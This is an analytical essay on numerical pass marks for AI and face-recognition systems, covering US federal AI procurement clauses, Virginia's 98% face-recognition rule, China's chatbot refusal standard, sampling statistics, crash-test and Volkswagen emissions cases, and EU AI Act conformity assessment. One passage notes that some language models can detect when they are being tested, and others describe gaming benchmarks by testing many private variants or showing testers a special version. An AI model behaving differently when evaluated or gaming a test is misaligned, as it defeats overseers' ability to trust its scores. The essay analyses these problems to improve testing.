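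The Energy Department's letter also addresses safety, mostly outside the parts on bias. Its definition of high-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect human health and safety. The department can also request information about adversarial testing before deployment, and contractors must provide a way to report harmful outputs. None of these provisions specifies a safety benchmark or sets a maximum rate of harmful responses.

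The government's clearest right to test models for safety is in a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and any other factor it chooses. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its outputs less truthful.

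GSA reached this wording after objections to its drafts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major concerns, including about the unbiased AI principles. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations called the principles ill-defined and urged GSA to remove them. GSA removed most references to them, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements, and now asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual responses. A contractor under this clause therefore promises less about ideology than one under the Energy Department's clause, but the government can still test its model for ideological content and stop using it.

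A right to test a model for safety does not set a minimum level of safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon standardise safety thresholds during procurement and continue benchmarking after purchase. This would bring defence buying closer to having a pass mark, but the pass mark would have all the coverage and sampling problems of safety benchmarks.

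### Who should run the tests

Most of the scores that agencies receive under M-26-04 come from the vendor selling the model. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors have a conflict of interest, because they can tune models to popular benchmarks and the industry often develops those benchmarks. Hickok also finds the documentation rules too vague. In its model card for Grok 4, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". At minimum, OMB requires a model card, but it sets no standard for the card's contents.

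Hickok adds that an earlier OMB memorandum on AI procurement, M-25-22, requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it. OMB presents the newer memorandum as a complement to the older one, so the earlier requirement should still apply. However, an official working from the newer checklist could easily overlook it.

The usual argument for relying on scores is that agencies cannot test models themselves. Many buy through resellers or software integrators, and OMB acknowledges that what they can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Agencies may also lack staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO),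 which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended action on the shortage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* also records 378 uses of AI across the Defense Department, which is a lot for a small staff to examine.

The point about access for testing is weaker now that GSA's clause is in force. Contractors must make best efforts to provide tools for testing the production system as the agency's users receive it, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Some AI companies prohibit outsiders from benchmarking their products, but the clause overrides conflicting terms of service (Wiley Rein, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Still, a promise of best efforts doesn't guarantee access, and a reseller may be unable to provide what the developer withholds.

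The staff shortage is a better argument, but it supports shared testing more than self-evaluation. Many agencies buy from the same few developers, so one competent team could test each model for all of them, and each agency could add questions about its own work. The government has only part of what shared testing would require. The blind tests that began in July are voluntary, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists only three initial tasks, all image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which would not help much in evaluating a benefits chatbot.

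*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. The additional reports would help an understaffed office only if it had someone to check them.

### Writing a score into a contract

A score on a system card comes from a test the vendor has already run. To make performance enforceable, the agency and the vendor have to agree on a test the delivered product must pass and on what happens if it fails.

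Agencies first need to define the test set. A benefits agency, for example, might assemble 3,000 messages based on past enquiries, including some from people in distress, with personal details removed. It could show bidders 100 of them so that they can see what they are promising, and keep the rest secret to make it harder to train a chatbot on the answers. The contract should also specify the grading rules, who settles disputes, and the exact configuration under test, including filters and system prompt. Agencies that have never built a test can consult a NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing customised evaluations.

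The agency then uses an acceptance test to determine whether it must take the product. Suppose it wants to reject any chatbot that gives a dangerous response to 1% or more of messages from distressed people. It could draw 300 such messages and allow no failures. As in the earlier 300-trial example, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing. But a chatbot with a true failure rate of only 0.2% would pass just 55% of the time, because 0.998^300 ≈ 0.55. If the agency instead uses 628 messages and allows two failures, the 1% chatbot still has about a 5% chance of passing, while the better one passes about 87% of the time. Both calculations assume independent trials and reliable grading. The number of questions therefore matters to a vendor negotiating a threshold, as well as the percentage.

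The contract also needs to limit retries. A chatbot with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 40% chance of passing at least once in 10 independent attempts. If the agency reuses the same questions, the vendor can fix the answers that failed. A sensible term would allow one or two more attempts, each on new questions, after the vendor explains what it changed.

Updated models need new tests, and GSA's clause gives agencies some time to run them. According to Zava, before replacing a model, a contractor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions together, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. The Pentagon's target for putting a new model into service is also 30 days. The seven-day notice of harmful changes is less useful for planning a retest because the period starts when the contractor identifies the change, by which time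 users may already have the altered model. An agency could address this by requiring a retest after every version change and on fixed dates, whether or not the contractor considers a change material.

A remedy works only if the vendor has something significant to lose. The Energy Department can withhold payment, which works well when the payment is large. But Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and withholding that amount would not give a company reason to retrain a model. Suspension, a bad performance record or loss of the contract would matter more. GSA's clause also makes contractors liable for some of the costs of decommissioning a system after termination for cause, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

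A failed retest also hurts agencies that have come to depend on the chatbot. The best remedy may be to keep using the old version until the new one passes, but the contractor cannot always offer that. When another company controls the model and decides to retire it, GSA's clause requires the contractor only to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The agency could then be entitled to reject the new model but unable to return to the old one.

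## Numerical pass marks in law and how makers respond to them

Few laws set a minimum score for AI systems. From 2022 until 1 July 2026, Virginia law let police use face recognition only if the algorithm had achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test. Under a Chinese national standard in force since November 2025, a chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer. How well such a threshold protects people depends on which errors are counted and how makers respond to it.

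### Virginia's 98% rule

The Virginia General Assembly's *SB741* (2022) replaced a near-ban on police face recognition with a list of authorised uses and an accuracy test. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) described Virginia as the first state to require an evaluation by NIST. Under the campus police provision, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, the state's purchasing division could approve only technology that NIST had evaluated in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The algorithm needed at least 98% true positives "within one or more datasets relevant to the application", and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year.

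The statute put no number on "minimal". The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for police and prosecutors, describes the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the Code. Suppose an algorithm finds 98.5% of people overall but only 96% of one ethnic group. It would fail the rule as summarized but might pass under the Code, if the purchasing division considers the 2.5-point gap minimal.

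In June 2025 the division sent police chiefs and sheriffs a list of approved facial recognition algorithms. Every algorithm on it had reached 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one evaluation, or at least three in the one-to-many evaluation, according to the Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025). A one-to-one system decides whether two photos show the same person, as a passport gate does. A one-to-many system searches a gallery for people who resemble the person in a photo, as a detective might with a still from a shop camera.

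The directive therefore asked for more datasets than the statute, which required only one. But the statute also used the word "relevant", and counting datasets can't show that they are relevant. An algorithm could get onto the list on one-to-one results alone, with no result for gallery searches. The one-to-many datasets also vary widely in difficulty. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that the best algorithms missed close to 0.1% of people when searching good portrait photos against a gallery of 12 million. On pictures from self-service kiosks, which cut off faces or caught people looking down, error rates were often above 20% even for the more accurate algorithms. A detective investigating a robbery may well have a picture more like those from the kiosks.

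The list covered particular versions, such as clearviewai-001 and idemia-011, and police were instructed to confirm with the vendor that they were using the same one. This was sensible, since developers send NIST prototypes from their research laboratories, but it would have been hard to do. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) notes that the State Police's supplier updated its algorithms automatically during routine maintenance. An unapproved version could therefore replace an approved one without any action by the police.

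Nobody found out whether the rule worked, because hardly any police agencies used the technology. None reported using it in 2023 or 2024, but when the department surveyed them, three of 154 said they had. Two had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third didn't know it had to report. The most common reasons for not using it were a lack of money and never having considered it. The Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2025) records no searches that year, and the force had stopped using its product in March 2024.

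The 2022 act then expired. Campus police are again forbidden to buy or deploy face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it, and the same restriction should have returned for local police. The section on the State Police had no version before 2022, so its expiry appears to leave that force without a specific rule.

### Misses and false matches

The heading of Virginia's list describes the one-to-many measure as "R=1, T=0", using NIST's symbols. A search algorithm gives every photo in the gallery a similarity score, and T is the minimum score a photo needs to be returned. If T is 0, the system returns its best candidates even if the resemblance is weak, and a person reviews them. R is the number of top candidates that count, so only the highest-scoring one counts when R is 1.

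Grother and colleagues define the false negative identification rate as the share of searches that miss someone who is in the gallery, and the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody. Virginia's 98% pass mark limits the false negative rate to 2%. It sets no limit on the false positive rate, which is practically 100% at a threshold of 0 because the system always returns somebody.

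Suppose the police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is in the gallery in 600 of them. An algorithm that just meets the 98% mark puts the right person first in 588 of those 600. In the other 400 searches, which the test leaves out, it can only return innocent people. The top candidate is therefore the wrong person in 412 of the 1,000 searches. The 98% score is accurate, but an officer would be badly mistaken to take it to mean that 98% of matches are right.

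False matches are the error that leads to wrongful arrests. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit, after a search using a blurry shop-camera image returned his driving licence photo. A pass mark for finding people who are in the gallery does not limit false matches.

The one-to-one route onto the list is somewhat better in this respect. NIST usually reports misses in one-to-one tests at a threshold that holds false matches to a fixed rate. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) uses a rate of one in a million comparisons for one of its charts. That is strict for a passport gate, but in a gallery of 12 million the same rate would produce about 12 false matches per search if the system compares the photo with every entry in turn.

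Virginia could have included a limit on false matches in its rule, but it would have had to accept more misses. Grother and colleagues calculated miss rates when no more than one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery could return a match. In 2021, the two most accurate algorithms at that setting missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery, and all the others in the comparison missed more than 8%, so none would have reached 98%. Algorithms have improved since, so a rule with both requirements might be achievable now.

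The omission also weakens the demographic condition. Grother's slides give false match rates for one Innovatrics algorithm at a single threshold, among men aged 20 to 35. It mistook two men from the same country in Eastern Europe for each other about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two from the same country in West Africa about once in 1,550. Two later versions of Innovatrics's software are on Virginia's list, and their rates may be more even. But an algorithm can miss members of every group equally rarely and still confuse members of one group with each other far more often, and measuring only misses would not reveal that difference.

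Virginia also addressed false matches in other ways. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, but allowed a defendant to use one as evidence of innocence. The State Police's model policy had to include confirmation by a second examiner. These safeguards are reasonable for a tool that only generates leads, but they depend on examiners being able to reject a lookalike, which is hardest when the picture is poor. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable, and a human had to decide.

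### China's 95% floor and 5% ceiling

China's standard for chatbots does limit both kinds of error. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654—2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in 2026. The standard describes three banks of test questions, which together must cover every language and type of output the service offers:

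- at least 2,000 questions to test whether the content of answers is acceptable
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

An assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each of the two refusal banks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. To test content, the assessor uses at least 1,000 questions with human graders and at least 1,000 with automated ones. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. A service that misses any of these marks is non-compliant on output safety.

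The maximum refusal rate on the second question bank makes the minimum on the first more meaningful, because a useless chatbot that refused everything would score 100% on the first bank but fail the second. Virginia's rule had no equivalent limit, so an algorithm was not penalized for returning a stranger as a match.

"Safety" in this standard is largely about politics and discrimination. The questions a chatbot should refuse have to cover only 17 of the 31 risks. Eight of these concern content such as incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information, and nine concern discrimination. Danger to someone's physical or mental health is a separate risk, and at least 20 of the 2,000 questions in the content bank must cover it. A provider could meet the 95% mark without testing whether its chatbot refuses any question about suicide. The questions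 a chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot satisfy the censors by having its chatbot refuse all questions on these subjects.

"GB" marks a Chinese national standard and "/T" marks it as recommended, so it is not compulsory in itself. The standard's main text requires the 90% content rate. The 95% and 5% figures appear only in an appendix of reference methods, while the main text requires only that a model refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

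A provider may nevertheless have little choice but to follow the standard. China's Interim Measures of 2023 require services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for these services and supports filing and registration. A provider that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way before offering its chatbot to the public. However, CSET comments that fierce competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are.

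Companies also helped write the test. The drafting organisations include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities and state bodies. The companies' engineers know what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in a pass mark their products can reach.

### How often a substandard system passes

A 95% mark on 300 questions allows 15 failures. Let q be the share of such questions that a chatbot wrongly answers. If the questions are independent draws from a large pool, its chance of passing is the sum of the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 15 failures:

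P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(300 − k), for k = 0 to 15

The table gives the results for three chatbots. The last column is for a stricter mark of 292 out of 300, or 97.3%.

| True refusal rate | Passes one test at 285 of 300 | Passes at least one of five | Passes one test at 292 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10.3% | 41.8% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 56.8% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 98.0% | over 99.9% | 45.4% |

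A chatbot that refuses only 93% of the requests it should refuse will pass the test about one time in ten. If its maker can run the test five times and report the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 42%, even though the chatbot has not improved.

The stricter mark would make a regulator fairly confident that any chatbot that passed had a true rate above 95%. But it would fail more than half of the chatbots whose true rate is 97%, which exceed the legal requirement. As with an agency's acceptance test, a larger sample works better. With 1,000 questions and the original 95% mark, the 93% chatbot would pass a single attempt only about 0.6% of the time, and would pass at least once in five attempts about 3% of the time.

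China's second refusal test also makes a substandard chatbot less likely to pass by chance. If results on the two tests are independent, a chatbot that refuses 93% of the questions it should and wrongly refuses 7% of the others passes both only about 1% of the time. The figure is 32% for a chatbot with rates of exactly 95% and 5%, and 96% for one with rates of 97% and 3%.

Five attempts at the Chinese test would not be fully independent if the assessor drew the questions for all of them from one bank of 500, because each sample would contain 60% of the bank. A provider that writes its own bank can improve its chances much more by writing easy questions than by relying on luck. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. That is good engineering practice if the final test uses different questions, but the clauses on training and output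 testing don't require this.

*China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) describes an AI company that failed one of the government reviews that preceded the standard, then passed on its second attempt. An employee said the reasons for the failure weren't clear, so the company asked its peers, guessed and made adjustments. The process took months. The company may have made its chatbot safer by the regulator's definition, or it may have worked out what the examiners were asking.

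### Strengthening the side that gets tested

Car makers have faced published crash tests for decades, so there is better evidence about how they respond. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. By 2016, according to IIHS, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned the top rating of "good".

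IIHS tested whether passengers had benefited too by crashing seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for driver protection, on the passenger's side. Only one, the 2016 Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating there, and the others ranged from acceptable to poor. In the worst case, a Toyota RAV4, the structure was pushed in about 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open.

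Seven cars is a small sample, and no manufacturer had cheated. IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. A buyer who took "good" to describe the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger side, and could not always have seen the difference by inspecting the structure, because some of the seven looked the same on both sides.

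AI developers could easily do the same without intending to mislead anyone. A company preparing for the Chinese test has a commercial reason to spend more time on the 17 risks in the refusal bank than on the other 14.

### Showing the tester a different product

Volkswagen went much further and installed software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency measured diesel cars' emissions in a laboratory, where a car on rollers follows a set pattern of speeds. The software recognised this procedure from signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges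 in the United States.

The cars did pass the official test, and repeating it every year would have produced the same good result. A different kind of test exposed the company. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads, and they published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20.

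Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests. Some language models can now detect when they are being tested, and they may have developed this ability in training without anyone intending it. The difference matters to a prosecutor who has to prove intent, but the test score is equally unreliable in both cases.

In AI, the best-documented recent case of a company presenting a special version to a tester involves Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025. Meta advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second. But the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this in small print. LMArena said Meta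 should have made it clearer, and changed its own policies. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the release. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best gets a higher score even if all are equally good. With 27 equal variants, the top score will on average be about two standard errors above the true one. If random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points, the gain is about 20 points. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed some of their conclusions.

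Other accusations against Meta are less settled. Some people alleged at the time that it had trained the models on test questions, which Meta denied. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

LMArena is not a safety test, and no law depended on its ranking. A company whose right to sell a product depended on a score would have a stronger motive to game it, but would also face penalties that LMArena cannot impose.

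### Evidence that crash ratings save lives

Makers' attention to tests can also benefit the public. IIHS has compared its ratings with road deaths. Drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test, which involves a larger part of the car's front, were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. A good side-impact rating was associated with a 70% lower risk of death when another vehicle struck the driver's side. The benefit of the 2012 corner test was smaller, at 12% fewer driver deaths in frontal crashes.

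IIHS conducted these studies of its own tests, and people who choose highly rated cars may drive more carefully. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex and the car's weight, and the two larger effects are too large to dismiss as a difference in driving style. If manufacturers had only learned to do well in barrier tests, the death rate would have stayed the same.

Protection on the passenger's side also improved once IIHS began to rate it. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group it rated in 2017 earned a good rating for passenger protection. The makers already knew how to protect passengers, and the published rating gave them a reason to do it.

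Crash tests have two advantages that AI pass marks so far lack. The test reproduces the kind of crash that kills people, so it is difficult to build a car that protects a dummy in a corner crash but not a person. Governments also record road deaths by vehicle model, so researchers can check whether a better rating means fewer deaths. No comparable register links chatbots' refusal rates to injuries. A legislature that copies crash ratings without collecting injury data will not be able to tell whether its pass mark is working.

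### Hidden questions, rotation and retesting

NIST's face recognition tests show how to keep a test hidden. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs on photographs they cannot access. Each developer may submit only one algorithm every four months, which limits how much it can learn from its scores. Chance has little effect on the scores because NIST runs hundreds of thousands of searches.

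Hiding test questions from a chatbot's developer is harder. Most testers reach the model over the internet, so their questions arrive on the developer's servers. After the first run, keeping the questions secret depends on the developer's promise not to keep or study them. A regulator could insist on running the model on its own machines, as NIST does with face recognition, or use each set of questions only once.

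Secrecy also helps only against makers who exploit the content of a test. Volkswagen needed no secret information, because its cars could recognize the test from the procedure itself. Secrecy would not have protected the passengers in the IIHS study either. IIHS could have protected them from the start, without crashing any more cars, by tossing a coin before each crash to decide which side to hit. Makers would then have had to strengthen both sides. Similarly, a chatbot test could draw refusal questions from all 31 of the risks China lists, without telling providers which would come up.

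The Chinese standard requires providers to update their question banks at least once a month. Rotation makes memorising old questions less useful, but it can also change how hard the test is. If March's questions are easier than February's, the same chatbot may fail with 94% in February and pass with 96% in March. Examining boards deal with this by repeating some secret questions from one sitting to the next and adjusting the mark. The regulator would have to control the question bank for this to work, since a provider updating its own could replace difficult questions with easy ones.

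A law can limit retries just as a purchase contract can. If a regulator wants to allow five attempts, it can raise the mark to compensate. At a mark of 288 out of 300, or 96%, the 93% chatbot has about a 2% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 10% chance over five. That is the risk the regulator accepted with a single attempt at 95%. Providers should also have to report every attempt, including those on variants they decided not to release.

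Retesting is most useful when the tester obtains the product as a customer would. A regulator could open ordinary accounts with a chatbot, mix test questions with everyday ones, and compare the results with those from the official test. This would reveal a special version like Meta's and make the test harder for a model to detect. It costs far less than buying cars and testing them on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency took a similar approach after the Volkswagen scandal, when it told manufacturers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions, without specifying them in advance.

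A regulator must also be able to act on a bad result. After the West Virginia findings, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

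## Benchmarks in European Union conformity assessment

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, chooses the measure, decides what level is good enough and declares the result. The Act sets no pass mark like Virginia's 98% or China's 95%. Benchmark scores also help determine which general-purpose models are subject to extra duties. A voluntary code lets a company skip some of the work those duties involve if its new model scores no higher than an older one.

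### What Article 15 requires

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could use it to plan a poisoning.

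Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

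Suppose a company tests its hiring software on 2,000 old job applications, and the software makes the same decision as experienced recruiters 88% of the time. If the company had set a threshold of 85%, the software passes. The Act does not settle whether 85% was a sensible choice. A competitor could set 75%, report 78%, and argue that this is appropriate because a person reads every rejected application. Fixing the threshold beforehand stops a company from trying several metrics and keeping the most flattering one. But an employer who reads "88% accurate" in the instructions also needs to know that the figure measures agreement with past recruiters, including any prejudices they had.

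Article 15 of the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It does not set a single passing percentage, which would be hard to justify because the article covers both software that reads X-rays and software that marks exams.

### Who checks the score

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. The table shows the main routes and their dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced these dates in July.

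| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric uses in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts and certain other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

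Assessment by the provider is called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to see the hiring software's 88% benchmark score before the software goes on sale.

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. It examines the provider's documents, can ask for more tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This review is a much stronger check on a benchmark score, but among the uses in Annex III it can apply only to biometrics. That would include a system that searches a gallery of faces for the police, but not a passport gate that only confirms a traveller's identity.

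Since the Omnibus, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has been responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task from one that performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. (Whether a careless notified body must compensate injured people is a separate question.)

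### Harmonised standards after the Omnibus

The Commission's request to the standards bodies covers accuracy and robustness separately from quality management. Conforming to the quality-management standard that CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 therefore cannot create a presumption under Article 40 that a system meets Article 15.

A quality-management standard is unlikely to contain a numerical score, because it concerns how a company sets, records and reviews its own criteria. A harmonised standard on accuracy need not contain a pass mark either. It could prescribe how to build a test set and report error rates but let the provider decide what rate is acceptable, in which case the presumption of conformity would depend on following the prescribed method of measurement.

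Gaps in the standards also affect who does the assessment. A provider of biometric software can choose internal control only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering the Act's technical requirements, which include data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Omnibus sets a similar condition where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all those requirements. The July standard alone would not be enough in either case.

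Late standards were a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were originally due to begin in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed starting the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready. If there is still no standard for accuracy in December 2027, and no common specification in its place, biometric providers will all need notified bodies at the same time.

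The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and existing product laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a company building a high-risk product could then follow one set of standards instead of two.

Many systems will be exempt from these rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date, it can go on selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A provider that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 might never have to declare the software's accuracy under the Act. The exemption suits products whose designs rarely change, such as lifts, better than software that changes every month, and providers and regulators will probably disagree about which updates are significant. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption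 ends on 2 August 2030.

### How capability scores classify general-purpose models

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models do not go through this kind of conformity assessment. Their providers have documentation and transparency duties. If a model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Under Article 51, a model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Assessors can use benchmarks to establish this. The Act also presumes it for any model whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. In addition, the Commission can classify a model itself if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

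- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
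- the number of registered end-users

The Commission could use high benchmark scores to classify a model below the computation threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model is above the threshold can cite low scores to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

Capability scores may become more important as more models pass the computation threshold. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to explore alternatives, including capability thresholds. A capability threshold would be closer to the Act's definition, but it would also give developers a stronger reason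 to want low scores.

### A proposal to add safety scores

A model that performs below the frontier on general tests can still be dangerous. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, gives the example of such a model helping with nuclear attacks or cyberattacks. The study proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, in which assessors would use both capability and safety benchmarks to classify a model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the work as an external study, and it does not represent Commission policy.

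Vanschoren recommends two tiers of testing to keep costs down. Every GPAI model would take inexpensive capability tests, along with tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that crossed a capability threshold, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk fields would go on to more thorough safety tests.

The first tier could miss some of the models that the proposal is meant to catch. It has no specific test for help with nuclear weapons or cyberattacks, so a mediocre model that gives such help could fall below the capability threshold, raise no red flag and receive no further testing. Adding a short set of questions on weapons and hacking to the first tier would help. It is also unclear whether one trigger is enough or a model must meet both. If both are required, a dangerous model of modest ability would still avoid further testing.

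Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature. Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and providers use their own safety frameworks, with few common standards. These are good reasons not to make a safety score decisive yet, but they are weaker reasons to ignore a bad score.

### The Code of Practice and its exemption

Providers of models with systemic risk can show how they meet their duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission published its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in July 2025. Following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Omnibus confirms that such codes do not give a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows the code in full has less legal protection than one that follows a harmonised standard.

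Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The signatory sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report.

Appendix 2 lightens this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for manipulation. The older model can serve as a reference if it meets three conditions:

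- It was on the market before the chapter's publication. Alternatively, it has been through the full risk assessment, the provider found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
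- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- After going through risk identification, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
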